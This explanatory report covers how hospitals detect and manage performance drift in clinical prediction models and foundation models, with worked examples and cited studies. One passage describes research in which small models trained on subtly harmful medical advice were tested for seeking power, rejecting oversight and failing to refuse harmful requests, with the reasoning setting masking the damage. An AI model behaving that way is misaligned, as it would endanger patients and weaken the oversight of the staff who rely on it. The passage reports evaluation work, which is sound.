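Some of what UCSF has learned would be hard to quantify. Average note length rose by about 5%, from 5,683 characters, but longer notes are not necessarily better. Yazdany compares a treatment plan she wrote herself with one from a scribe. Hers explains her priorities and what to do if symptoms return, while the scribe's is mostly a list of drugs and doses. She doesn't use the scribe for treatment plans because writing them helps her think through the case.

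Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measured performance. Julia Adler-Milstein, who leads the programme's parent division, says in UCSF's *Who We Are* that physicians widely regard scribes as valuable, but measured time savings are concentrated among those who had spent the most time on documentation. Physicians could therefore keep rating a scribe highly while its notes got worse.

UCSF is building language models to find critical safety events in physicians' comments, which would help staff connect related reports. UCSF's *IMPACC News* describes a broader move from periodic manual checks to continuous monitoring, with criteria for when a person must step in. But 88% of physicians submitted no comments, so UCSF will also need other ways to find the errors those physicians see.

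### What the FDA's adverse-event database can show

In the United States, serious incidents can also reach the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events involving medical devices, including deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, and individual clinicians and patients don't have to report anything. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports.

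Price cites a study by Babic and colleagues, which found that five devices accounted for 98% of all reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Most reports described the problem only as a malfunction, and many lacked basic details such as the date or place of the event. Without a date, nobody can tell whether an error happened before or after a software update. Another study found that almost a third of the reports on medical devices in general were late, most by more than six months. Yet 43% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance.

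More complete reports would still be weak evidence of drift, because the database collects individual events without counting how often hospitals use each device. If reports on a device rise from five to ten in a year, its error rate may have doubled, or twice as many hospitals may have bought it. Drift can also make a familiar kind of error more frequent. In the screening example, a patient missed after sensitivity fell looks the same as one missed before.

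The database is more useful for learning how devices fail. Price cites Lyell and colleagues, who found that most reports on AI devices involved technical faults, but that problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. A hospital can use such findings to decide what to ask its staff about.

### Getting more from clinicians' feedback

When a hospital prompts clinicians about randomly chosen cases, it knows how many cases it asked about. If UCSF's software had asked about 2% of the 50,123 encounters, it would have sent about 1,000 prompts, or roughly two per physician over 16 months. If physicians had answered half of them, UCSF would have collected slightly more ratings than the 467 voluntary comments, and from a much broader group of physicians.

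Dai and colleagues recommend guiding feedback towards safety, so the prompt should ask something specific, such as whether a drug, dose or diagnosis was wrong. Physicians may be more likely to answer when they have found an error, so the hospital should also follow up on some unanswered prompts. It can send extra prompts about patients for whom errors are more likely, and weight the results as in expert review. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, warn that scribe errors pose disproportionate risks to some speakers, including patients with speech disorders.

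For the screening model, the best time to prompt a clinician is when they diagnose the condition in a patient the model had cleared. If half of the missed patients eventually get a diagnosis and clinicians answer 40% of the prompts, a fifth of misses will lead to a report. If misses then doubled, reports would rise from 29 to 58 a quarter, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The software could count these misses without asking anyone, but the clinician may know the reason for a miss, such as a new drug that lowers a value the model relies on.

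Prompts don't help when clinicians fail to notice an error, so the hospital also needs second reads. A second clinician could check 200 randomly chosen scribe drafts against the recordings, without seeing the first clinician's edits. If the second reader finds important errors in 20 drafts and the first clinician had corrected 8 of those, the estimated catch rate is 40%. Tracking this rate helps the hospital tell whether fewer edits mean better drafts or less careful reading. But with only 20 such drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the hospital would need to combine several batches. It could also repeat the experiment by Biro and colleagues yearly with its own staff, using invented messages so that no patient is at risk.

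Siontis and colleagues recommend building feedback into clinicians' routine work. A report button beside the model's output can automatically attach the case, time and model version, so that staff can match reports with updates. One named person should read every report and reply with what the investigation found, even if the model was working normally, because clinicians who never hear back have little reason to report again. That person can also send the reply to the tool's other users and ask whether they have seen the problem, which may prompt more reports.

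## Preventing drift in models a hospital controls

A hospital that can change a model's inputs, settings or coefficients can prevent some declines in performance and correct others. The cheapest measures are those taken before launch.

### Choosing inputs and testing before launch

Developers can start by leaving out inputs that reflect a hospital's habits more than its patients' health, such as the time at which a doctor ordered a test. Removing order times can make the model less accurate at first, because they also help it predict. In an invented example, a model tested on patients from the same year as its training data reaches an AUC of 0.82 with order times and 0.80 without them. On patients from two years later, it reaches 0.75 with order times and 0.79 without them. A hospital that plans to keep this model for several years would do better with the version without order times.

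Only a test on later years can reveal that difference. If developers split their patients at random, the training and test groups share scanners, codes and treatments. They should fit the model to, say, 2019–2022 and test it on 2023 and 2024 separately. Guan and colleagues describe a study, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, of four models that predict deaths in hospital. The models could remain effective for over a year before gradually declining. Ten-fold cross-validation, a common way of testing a model on random parts of its own data, was of limited use in predicting how long they would stay effective.

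The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients with its outputs hidden. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports a five-week silent trial at Stanford of 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUC than in the earlier test on stored records, and the average fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The smallest drop was for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) and the largest for sodium (0.79 to 0.71).

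The researchers suggest three possible reasons. The data may have drifted, since the stored records ended in 2021 and the trial took place in early 2023. Some data that seemed available in the research database may not have been available when the live model ran. The team also had to match each input in that database to a field in the live record system, and some matches were imperfect. The last two are installation faults, which a hospital can fix before launch.

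A silent trial can also expose a badly chosen test group. If developers left out patients who went home within a day, the test results would not apply to live use, because nobody knows at admission which patients will leave that soon.

Stanford's trial cost less than $300 in cloud computing, not counting staff. For the screening model in the earlier example, a trial would take six to eight weeks: two to four weeks to include enough patients with the condition, plus 30 days for the last labels. The hospital should keep the results, because they are the last that the model's alerts have not influenced.

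### Agreements about inputs

After launch, the team that runs the model needs advance notice of changes to the model's inputs. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that this team follow hospital news and join the relevant mailing lists, and that administrators and clinicians help judge how a change will affect the model. A written agreement with each department that supplies data is more reliable. It should list the inputs the model uses, name a contact and set a notice period.

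| What will change | Who knows first | What to do before the change |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test or kit | The laboratory | Measure the same samples with both kits and work out a conversion. |
| A scanner or its software | The radiology department | Run the model silently on scans from the new machine. |
| Disease or laboratory codes | The coding and laboratory teams | Match each old code to a new one and rerun the model on recent records. |
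| Record software | The IT department | Compare every input from the old and new systems for the same patients. |

A conversion doesn't require data on patient outcomes, so it can be ready on the day of the change. If a new kit gives readings 10% higher than the old one, the software divides them by 1.1 before they reach the model. This works only if both kits measure the same thing, so it would not have worked for the newer troponin tests described earlier.

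Some faults will occur without warning, so the software should also block inputs that fail basic checks. If an essential value is missing, impossible or too old, the software should display "no score" and give the reason. A low score would be dangerous in that situation, as with the outdated lactate tests in Bern.

Corbin and colleagues found that their models performed better when more inputs were available, and suggest requiring a minimum number. But patients with few recorded values may be new to the hospital, and a strict minimum would block scores for many of them. The hospital should count the patients who lose a score and make sure staff assess them in the usual way.

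### Three kinds of update

When a model's risk estimates have become wrong, the hospital can correct them without rebuilding the model. The usual correction works on log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition:

log odds (new) = a + b × log odds (old)

Adjusting the intercept estimates a and leaves the calibration slope, b, at 1, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Full recalibration estimates both a and b. Retraining refits the whole model.

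The table of invented data in the first section shows how an intercept adjustment works. In year 2, the model gave 160 patients a risk of 40% and 840 patients a risk of 2.5%.

1. The hospital adds up the predictions. They imply 64 + 21, or 85 patients with the condition, but only 40 had it.
2. Software searches for the factor that brings the total down to 40. The answer is 0.375, so a is ln(0.375), or −0.98.
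3. In the alert group, the old odds of 6 to 9 become 0.667 × 0.375 = 0.25, a risk of 20%. In the rest, the risk falls to just under 1%.
4. The new predictions imply 32 patients with the condition in the alert group and 8 in the rest, which matches the observed numbers in both groups.

The match is exact in both groups because the only change was that the condition had become rarer. Doctors who give a drug only when the risk is above 30% would now leave the alert group untreated, which raises the net benefit from −23 to zero. Recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUC stays the same. But if the software sends an alert whenever the risk exceeds a fixed threshold, recalibration changes how many alerts staff receive, so the hospital has to review that threshold at the same time.

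Forty cases are enough for a rough correction. The 95% confidence interval for the alert group's risk runs from 15% to 26%, entirely below 30%. Estimating the slope takes more data, because its margin of error in this example is about ±0.25 with 40 cases, and reducing that to ±0.1 would take about 240.

| Update | What it repairs | What it leaves wrong | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the intercept | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone | Risks that are too extreme | Tens of cases |
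| Full recalibration | Risks that are also too extreme or too similar | The ranking of patients | Hundreds of cases |
| Retraining | Inputs whose meaning has changed | Anything the new data don't show | Often thousands of patients |

The intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed needed the second kind of update because its calibration slope had fallen to 0.71. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of zero, recalibration changes a predicted risk of 80% to 73% and a predicted risk of 5% to 11%. The Stanford project used 14,000 test orders for each of its models, which gives an idea of the scale of retraining.

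Neither of the first two updates would have reduced the false positives at the Veterans Health Administration. Its score flags the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, and correcting the risks doesn't change which patients those are. The agency would have had to flag fewer patients or retrain the model to rank patients better.

A hospital should choose the simplest update that repairs the error, because each additional number it estimates adds chance error. It can fit all three updates to older data and compare how they perform on the most recent months.

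### Scheduled and triggered updates

Direct comparisons of scheduled and triggered updates appear to be scarce, but triggered updates did better in the Toronto simulation by Subasri and colleagues. Davis and colleagues' ten-year study of a surgical readmission model also supports triggered updates. A yearly schedule would have updated the model unnecessarily in six of those years, and in the two years when it needed two updates, one of them would probably have come late.

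However, a trigger that tracks only inputs can miss a condition becoming rarer. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that a hospital can monitor the recalibration equation even when the model itself is too complex for standard methods. If a moves away from 0 or b from 1 by more than chance would explain, the hospital recalibrates. A sensible combination is to check calibration on a schedule and update the model only when the check shows a need.

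### How an update can do harm

Retraining on recent patients can make a model worse at recognising rare conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000 and the hospital retrains on its last 5,000 patients, the new data have a 61% chance of containing no cases. Guan and colleagues list several remedies, such as mixing older cases into the new training data or freezing the most important parts of the model. The hospital should also test every new version on a stored set of rare cases.

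An update can also replace errors that staff know how to spot with unfamiliar ones. Suppose the old version is wrong about 100 patients, and staff catch 70 of these errors because they have learned when to distrust the model. The new version is wrong about only 80 patients, but 50 of the errors are of a new kind. If staff catch 70% of the familiar errors and 20% of the new ones, they miss 49 errors instead of 30, so care gets worse even though the model is more accurate. To limit this, the hospital can compare the two versions case by case and tell staff which kinds of patient the new one gets wrong.

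Retraining a model on records it has already influenced can cause harm that is hard to notice. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when doctors adopt a model's predictions and developers then retrain it on the resulting records. When doctors accepted every prediction, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with the number of updates, which did not happen without this feedback. They also simulated the feedback loop on real intensive-care data and varied how much doctors trusted the model.

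An invented example shows why the errors accumulate. A model wrongly flags 90 of 900 healthy patients (10%), and doctors record all 90 as having the condition. The next version learns from these records that such patients are ill, and it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 810, for a total of 171 (19%). After another update, the total is 244 (27%). A monitor that relied on the records would miss the rise, because they list every flagged patient as ill.

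Effective treatment causes the opposite error through the performativity described earlier. In that example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would have fallen ill without treatment, but doctors treated 80 of the 100 and only 24 fell ill. A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk for such patients at 24%. If doctors treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40 of every 100 would fall ill. An intercept adjustment based on the same records would produce the same error.

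University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 simulation by Vaid and colleagues that covered 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai and at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It examined three situations:

- A hospital retrains a model after using it. Retraining can help at first but then make the model worse, because successful treatment has changed how patients' symptoms relate to their outcomes.
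- A hospital builds a new model after using a different one. If a sepsis model has prevented some deaths, a later model of the risk of death learns from distorted records.
- A hospital uses two models at once. When staff act on one model's prediction, the other's is out of date, so it needs fresh data.

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals log every patient whose care a prediction has influenced. Because of the second situation, this log has to cover all the hospital's models, including retired ones. Dropping these patients from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining patients may be the ones doctors considered healthier. Adam and colleagues propose discarding only the records whose labels are probably wrong. Corbin and colleagues developed a way to randomise whether clinicians see the model's output. Patients whose doctors didn't see it provide outcomes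 that the output didn't influence, though the ethical limit on randomising treatment applies here too.

### Predetermined change control plans

If a model counts as a medical device, its manufacturer may also need a regulator's permission to change it. The manufacturer can describe the kinds of updates it intends to make in a predetermined change control plan. Once the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission each time.

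The FDA first discussed predetermined change control plans in 2019 and issued its current guidance in August 2025, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. Manufacturers can use one in all the main routes to the US market. For the screening model, a plan might allow yearly intercept adjustments based on at least 100 new cases, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above an agreed limit. The plan would not cover adding a new input.

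Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act similarly exempts a change from a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale, if the manufacturer determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. It remains unclear which other changes are substantial enough to require a new assessment. In Britain, the medicines regulator has published 44 recommendations from an independent commission. They include continuous monitoring after approval and the power to withdraw products that stop working, but they are not law (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*).

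Despite these plans, continually updated devices are not yet common. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer, notes that most medical AI in use is still effectively locked, meaning it does not change after approval. A hospital that develops its own model can still write the same three-part plan for internal use, which would stop its team from choosing the acceptance limits after seeing the results.

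### AEGIS and its four decisions

The regulations don't specify which measurements should determine whether an update goes ahead. AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is an attempt to turn such a plan into explicit rules. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the AEGIS paper on 13 October 2026. The details below come from the March preprint by Afdideh and colleagues.

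In each round, the developers retrain the model on all the data collected so far and test it on a fixed set of patients whom they never use for training. In the sepsis version, the software then makes the first of these four decisions that applies:

1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the first approved version.
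3. Approve it conditionally, with extra monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of 34 key inputs have shifted or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. Approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the current version's sensitivity on the newest patients is too low or too far below its sensitivity on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the key inputs have shifted. This alarm is independent of the decision on a new version, so the software can reject the new version while warning that the current one is unsafe, leaving the hospital with no good version to use.

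The team tested the rules on public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients, using 4,067 of them as the fixed test set.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 81% | 88% | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Same hospital | 70.2% | 95% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 69.7% | 96% | Approve, with alarm |
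| 9 | Same hospital | 82% | 86% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with distorted values and many wrong labels | 43% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

The test covered every decision, but the researchers designed the later rounds to ensure this. They describe the thresholds as illustrative and the models as unsuitable for clinical use. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay, so it recognised sepsis in past records instead of predicting it.

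The results also show weaknesses in the rules. In round 8, the new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below that of the first approved version, so it should have gone to clinical review, as the slightly better version in round 7 did. If 80% of the inputs in a batch had shifted, the shift would trigger neither conditional approval nor an alarm, because 80% falls between the ranges for the two.

At the 8.8% rate of sepsis in the initial training data, the round 7 version would raise about 46 false alarms per 1,000 patients and the round 9 version about 131. The AUC barely changed (0.922 and 0.919), so retraining had mainly moved the point at which the model raises an alert. Nurses would have noticed the difference at once, but the new version still met the approval rules because its specificity was above 60%. A hospital that copies this approach should also limit how much an update can change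 the number of alerts.

A second test, on a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, showed what looks like forgetting. The fixed test set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. As the researchers added about 1,050 scans from before surgery to the training data, the model's score for overlap with experts' outlines rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on new scans but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on the fixed set. The software rejected all five updated versions. The alarm in this test was less convincing, because it went off whenever the newest batch scored lower than the one before, even by 0.003. That would happen about half the time even with no real change.

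The published version of *AEGIS* adds a test of how well the system detects real differences between hospitals. Its AUC for detecting a shift rose from 0.82 to 1.00, and it reliably raised the alarm at batches of about 500 patients, with no false alarms. An intensive-care unit that admits five patients a day would need about 100 days to collect that many. The shift score also covers only changes in the inputs, and the paper leaves concept drift for future work.

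### Causes that no measure removes

None of these measures can prepare a model for a new disease. The training data contain no patients with it, tests on past years can't include it, and nobody can give notice of it. The hospital can't make even the simplest repair until it has outcomes for patients with the disease. Suppose 10 of these patients arrive each day and 20% of them die within 30 days. The hospital needs 20 days to admit the first 40 patients who will die and another 30 days to learn their outcomes. By then, 500 patients with the disease have arrived. In the meantime, the hospital can withhold the model's scores for these patients and rely on clinicians' judgment.

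The hospital also has little control over which patients come to it or how quickly treatment improves elsewhere. It can correct the model for such changes only once enough outcomes have accumulated, which may take years for a small group of patients. If staff rely on the model too much, recalibrating or retraining it won't fix that, and a more accurate version may encourage them to check less.

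## How foundation models change in use, and how to notice

A hospital that uses an outside company's foundation model can write the prompts, choose which documents the model searches and decide when to update its own software, but the provider can change the model itself.

### Where the changes come from

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) divides the provider's changes into two kinds. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance its hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider serves a different model under the same name or retires the model. Other changes start in the hospital or in medicine. The last three examples in this table are invented.

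| What changes | Example | How the hospital can find out |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider runs the model (version drift) | On 1 July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stayed the same. | Sometimes from the provider's website, otherwise only by testing |
| The model behind the name (product drift) | Since 8 October 2026 Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. | From the provider's changelog, or by testing |
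| Prompts, documents or tools | Staff shorten a scribe's instructions, and its drafts stop listing allergies. | From the hospital's own change records |
| Medical knowledge | A new guideline halves a drug's dose, and the model still gives the old one. | From people who follow the guidelines |
| Patients | More patients arrive with very long records, which the model summarises badly. | From expert review of recent cases |

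Facchini read the documentation and contracts of five providers and one hosting company in October 2026. The companies gave dates for replacements and retirements, but not for most changes in how a model runs. OpenAI, for instance, states that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Providers announced changes on web pages and not in the model's responses, so a hospital that monitors only the responses will miss them. Many hospitals also buy their scribe or chatbot from a vendor that rents the model from another company, and either company can change it.

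The hospital's own changes are easier to trace, but staff can underestimate them. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that new prompt templates, search methods or documents can change what a product does without any change to its code. An outdated answer can come from a provider's update or from a stale search index. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, treats these as separate kinds of failure because different teams have to repair them.

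Outdated knowledge, a form of concept drift, is the hardest of these changes to detect by testing. If a guideline changes and the model doesn't, the model's output still matches the answers the hospital stored when it built its test. Someone has to track guideline changes, correct the stored answers and rerun the affected questions. Adding the new guideline to the documents the model searches may solve the problem, but the hospital has to test whether the model then follows it.

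### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy on 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1% to 38%.

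The result that drew most attention, from the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). But every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check.

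The revised paper includes 500 composite numbers as well. Its results show how much the choice of test cases matters.

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version did better on Chen and colleagues' composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the numbers were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor such as 2 or 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. A clinical test set can also mislead if it contains only patients with the disease, because a model that begins to diagnose everyone would appear to improve.

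Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to how the study scored computer code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started adding extra text around the code, and the original test did not check whether the code itself was correct. They conclude that the study found a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) but no loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt). Providers regularly adjust behaviour through further training, which is much cheaper than building a new model.

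A change in a model's behaviour can harm a hospital as much as a loss of capability. If the hospital's software copies a medication list from the model's reply into the record, one added sentence can break the transfer even when every drug is correct. The June version also often did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June. A prompt that a hospital has carefully tested can therefore stop working after an update.

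### Changes measured in 2025 and 2026

Few studies have measured how foundation models change in medical use. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the replies for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the answer does not replace medical advice. The share of language models' replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Among models that also interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

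The study compares different models, so it measures what a hospital might lose by moving to a newer one. It does not show that the medical content got worse. Doctors using a summarising tool may not miss the disclaimers, but a patient chatbot that relied on the model to add them would have lost a safeguard, and an accuracy test would not have detected the loss. The hospital can display the disclaimer itself, and it can test for every behaviour it relies on as well as for correct answers.

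The evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same comes from outside medicine. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. He sent the same 5,400 requests to GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026, using the same dated name, which is supposed to identify one fixed version. The extra money the model recommended for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the extra for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero.

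As a group, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two dates by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. The prompts were identical to the byte. When he repeated the test five weeks later, the elite-university effect had moved by only 0.01, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the larger shift over the year. But he had not recorded which model answered in 2025, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it. A model's fairness towards patients could shift in the same way, and a hospital that tested for it only once would miss the change.

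The same study also shows that an unchanged model can look unstable. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single run. A hospital that tested the model once in each half might have wrongly concluded that the provider had updated it.

### Asking the same questions again

To separate a real change from this kind of noise, a hospital first has to measure the noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the test like a laboratory scale, which staff check against itself and against known weights before they trust it. A hospital could adapt his method as follows, with invented numbers:

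1. It chooses 200 questions from its own use of the model and fixes the prompt and every setting.
2. It asks all of them twice on the same day. If 10 pairs of answers differ in substance, the normal mismatch is 5%.
3. It makes a deliberate change, such as removing an instruction from the prompt, and checks that the mismatch rises. Kaplan instead trained models on known amounts of harmful advice.
4. It asks the questions again every week. If 24 answers now differ from the stored ones, that is more than four standard deviations above normal, and something has changed.
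5. Experts read the changed answers and decide whether they are better or worse.
6. If the hospital finds no change, it works out how large a change it could have missed. With 8 wrong answers out of 200 on both dates, the true error rate could still have risen from 4% to almost 8%.

The two versions of GPT-4 gave different answers to 63% of the prime-number questions. Accuracy fell by only 33 points because the June version got the primes wrong but also got many composites right that the earlier version had missed. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers changed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

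Comparing answers question by question also shows whether a small fall in accuracy is real, which you can't tell from the two percentages alone. GPT-4's score on the licensing exam fell by about 15 questions. That fall would be unlikely to be due to chance if 20 answers became wrong and 5 became right, but it could plausibly be due to chance if 60 became wrong and 45 became right.

Kaplan's experiments suggest three precautions. He trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether they sought extra power, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. In a preliminary run over seven such traits, the overall score did not change even though some traits clearly did, so a hospital should report each kind of task separately. Most of the noise came from the tested models, not the LLM judge that scored them, so adding questions improved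 precision more than a better judge would have. But six rewordings of one question do not count as six independent questions, because their answers tend to change together.

Third, a hospital should test a model with the reasoning setting it uses in care, and test again before it shortens or disables reasoning to save time or money. Reasoning is the text some models generate before they answer. It is often adjustable, and providers can change the default. One of the two models used reasoning, and even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. These were small models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, so the effect may differ in commercial ones.

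Kaplan also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testing with single questions could miss such a change, so a hospital whose chatbot holds long conversations with patients needs to test whole conversations.

### Do changes in patients matter less?

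*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should stop assuming that language models get worse as their patients change. A conventional sepsis model learns one task from one group of patients, so it overfits to that group and gets worse as patients and outcomes diverge from the training data. A general language model is not trained for one clinical task or population, so almost every clinical use already differs from its training data, and a further change in patients need not make it worse. Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary for other reasons, including prompts, outdated knowledge and the setting in which staff use it.

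One proposal is to monitor capabilities that several tasks share, such as summarising, extracting information and translating. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff report a few omissions in each task, too few to form a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it discovers that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it shortens the input for all three tasks.

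Pooling counts across tasks makes it easier to detect a change that affects all of them, but can hide a change in only one. Suppose three tasks each produce 1,000 texts a month, and 1% of the texts normally omit something important. If the rate rises to 1.5% everywhere, each task has 15 omissions instead of 10, which could easily be chance, but the pooled count rises from 30 to 45, almost three standard deviations. If the rate doubles in the discharge instructions alone, that task's count rises by more than three standard deviations and the pooled count by fewer than two. Staff therefore need to watch both the pooled count and the count for each task, as with data pooled from several hospitals.

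The argument about populations is weaker than the case for pooling. Conventional models don't always decay; several of those described earlier held steady for a year or more. Language models can also get worse when the patients change. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of summaries of short records and 10% of summaries of long ones. If long records rise from a tenth of the total to four-tenths because the hospital admits more patients with chronic illnesses, the overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 5.2%, even though the model was never fitted to the earlier patients.

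Kellogg and colleagues partly accept this. They expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and say very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. Their argument is therefore a reason for a hospital to look for causes besides a change in patients, but not to stop checking results by language, age or length of record. They offer no data on whether monitoring by capability finds faults sooner.

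To notice changes in a model, the hospital has to know where staff use it, which can be difficult in practice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people may write prompts for private use without reporting them, and suggest rewarding people who report theirs. They also recommend that staff who find a weakness in one model check related models for it, because many share training data and methods.

### Betting on the next note

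Repeated questions test a model on cases the hospital chose in advance. Live notes also reflect today's patients and clinicians, but they can change in many ways, so staff have to choose what to track. If they track one feature, such as length, they will miss most other changes. If they track everything at once, random variation will hide a modest change. And if they search the notes for any difference, they will always find one, even when nothing has changed beyond random variation.

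Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, solve the last problem by making the software commit to a guess before it sees the next note. The method works as follows:

1. The hospital sets aside a calibration set of notes from before any change. The software may not use them to form its guesses.
2. The software studies the other notes so far and guesses when they changed and how. It turns the guess into a score from 0 to 1, which is high for notes that look like the later ones.
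3. When the next note arrives, the software scores it and subtracts the average score of the calibration set. The difference, r, is the return on the bet.
4. It updates its winnings, M, and then revises its guess for the following note.
5. It raises an alarm when the winnings pass a limit.

The winnings start at zero and follow the rule

M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + 0.5 × r)

The software adds 1 at every note as a new stake because nobody knows when a change will begin. The factor 0.5 limits how much the software risks on each bet.

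Suppose the software bets that drafts have begun to omit the introductory sentence, which 20% of the calibration notes lack. A new note without the sentence scores 1, so r is 0.8 and the bet multiplies the money by 1.4. A note with the sentence scores 0, so r is −0.2 and the bet multiplies the money by 0.9. The software adds 1 to the winnings before each bet, so if only the third of the first four notes has the sentence, the winnings go from 0 to 1.4, 3.4, 3.9 and 6.9.

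If nothing has changed, 20% of new notes lack the sentence, and the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The software then cannot make money on average, however it changes its guesses, because it makes each guess before seeing the note. It places one stake per note, and its winnings on average equal the total staked, so the false-alarm interval, the average number of notes it takes to reach a limit of 300, is at least 300 notes. If the share without the sentence has risen to 60%, the winnings grow by about 17% a note and pass 300 after roughly 25 notes, provided the software has already guessed correctly.

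The guarantee is exact only if the calibration set perfectly represents the earlier notes. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 30 calibration notes were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate.

The researchers tried two main ways of forming the guess. One turns each note into 384 numbers, finds the date that best divides the notes into two groups, and trains a classifier to tell the earlier notes from the later ones. The other uses a language model to list the topics in each note, finds the topics whose frequency changed most, and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the doctor removed unnecessary content. A combined monitor averages the winnings of both. When the researchers made restaurant reviews mention the atmosphere more often, the second method usually found the right question, and it raised the alarm sooner than a monitor that was given a description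 of the change from the start.

### The scribe update at UCSF

The clinical test used notes from the rheumatology department at UCSF. The vendor of the AI scribe updated the model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date and the aim of improving it for rheumatology. Zhou and colleagues took 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it. They compared each draft of the patient's history with the version the doctor signed, so the monitors tracked changes in the doctors' edits as well as in the drafts.

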